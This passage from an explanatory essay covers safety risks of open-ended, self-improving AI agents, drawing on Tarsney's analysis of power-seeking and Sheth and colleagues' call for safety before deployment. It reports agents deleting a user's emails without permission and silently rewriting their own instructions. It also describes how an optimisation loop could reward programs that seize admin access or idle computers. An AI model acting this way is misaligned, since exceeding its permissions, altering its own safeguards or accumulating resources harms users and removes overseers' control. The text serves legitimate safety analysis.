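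A flaw in a widely used artifact, such as an agent's skill, can also affect every task that depends on it. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) mentions a public collection of more than 5,400 skills for an agent called OpenClaw, in which a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. However, a small library of widely used parts is easier to inspect than thousands of single-use programs.

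### Resources and control

Omohundro and Bostrom argue that capable agents with very different goals would all try to get money, computing power and access to other systems. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines when this is true. He considers an agent that always chooses whatever it expects to serve its goals best, and an observer who knows almost nothing about those goals.

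In Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other does, and more. Tarsney proves that the agent is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the extra power would improve the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is, the agent is almost certain to choose that position and may accept some loss or risk to get there.

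Real choices are rarely so simple, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what such an agent will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The chance of success depends on what the agent wants:

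| Goal | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome three times as likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid one bad outcome | 100% | 92% |
| Reach one good outcome | 11% | 25% |

Tarsney concludes that the argument is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything is attractive whatever the goal. It is much less predictive when many agents limit one another and pursuing power is risky. He doesn't argue that real AI systems will have randomly chosen goals, and he says their training might make them avoid power.

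The modified loop could favor programs that gain power, even if no agent in it sought power. It keeps whatever reduces the time or other resources needed for many tasks, and a program that obtained administrator access or took over idle computers might do that very well. If the system counted only hours, using ten computers instead of one would count as a saving. Counting computer time and money as well would remove part of this advantage. It is harder to assign a number to permissions, so the designers would probably have to fix them outside the loop, where no artifact could change them.

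### Safety before deployment

Sheth and colleagues argue that researchers should deal with such risks before anyone deploys open-ended AI. Their main reason follows from Hughes and colleagues' definition of novelty. If a system keeps producing artifacts that are harder to predict, a safety test on today's artifacts may not predict how safe later ones will be. Even if an observer correctly judges one artifact's expected harm to be acceptable, a later artifact's may not be. The usual practice of testing a finished model once, before release, is therefore not enough.

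Sheth and colleagues also describe failures in existing agents, which they present as early signs of the problem. One OpenClaw agent started deleting a user's emails after it lost an earlier instruction to ask first, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own settings, and nobody noticed for two weeks. These agents weren't fully open-ended. The cases show that a long-running agent can lose or change its own safeguards, but not how often a fully open-ended system would.

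Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an unavoidable trade-off, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They give examples but no proof. The claim seems too strong, because a better method of inspection could make a system safer without slowing it down or limiting what it makes. A weaker claim, that developers under pressure will often sacrifice safety for speed and novelty, is easier to defend.

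Some researchers reply that open-ended methods can improve safety, such as by finding unusual inputs that make a model fail, and that too much caution would delay valuable discoveries. Sheth and colleagues agree with the first point and say they don't want to restrict all development. They would allow more freedom in art and games than in medicine or robotics. Their suggestions include limiting how much more complex each artifact can be than the last, letting people decide which artifacts the system may build on, and using simple automatic monitors that pass suspicious cases to more capable ones.

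The Darwin Gödel Machine already had some protections. Its agents ran in isolated environments with time limits, and the archive recorded every change. The researchers found no sign of harmful behavior, but the agents used models that are now old and worked on ordinary programming benchmarks.

A safety review would fit most naturally in the third step of the modified loop, before an artifact enters the working library and becomes available for every task. Reviewers could spend the most time on the broadest artifacts, which would do the most damage if something was wrong with them. But two artifacts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, just as a drill and a bit are useful only together. Reviewers would therefore have to recheck old artifacts as the library grew.
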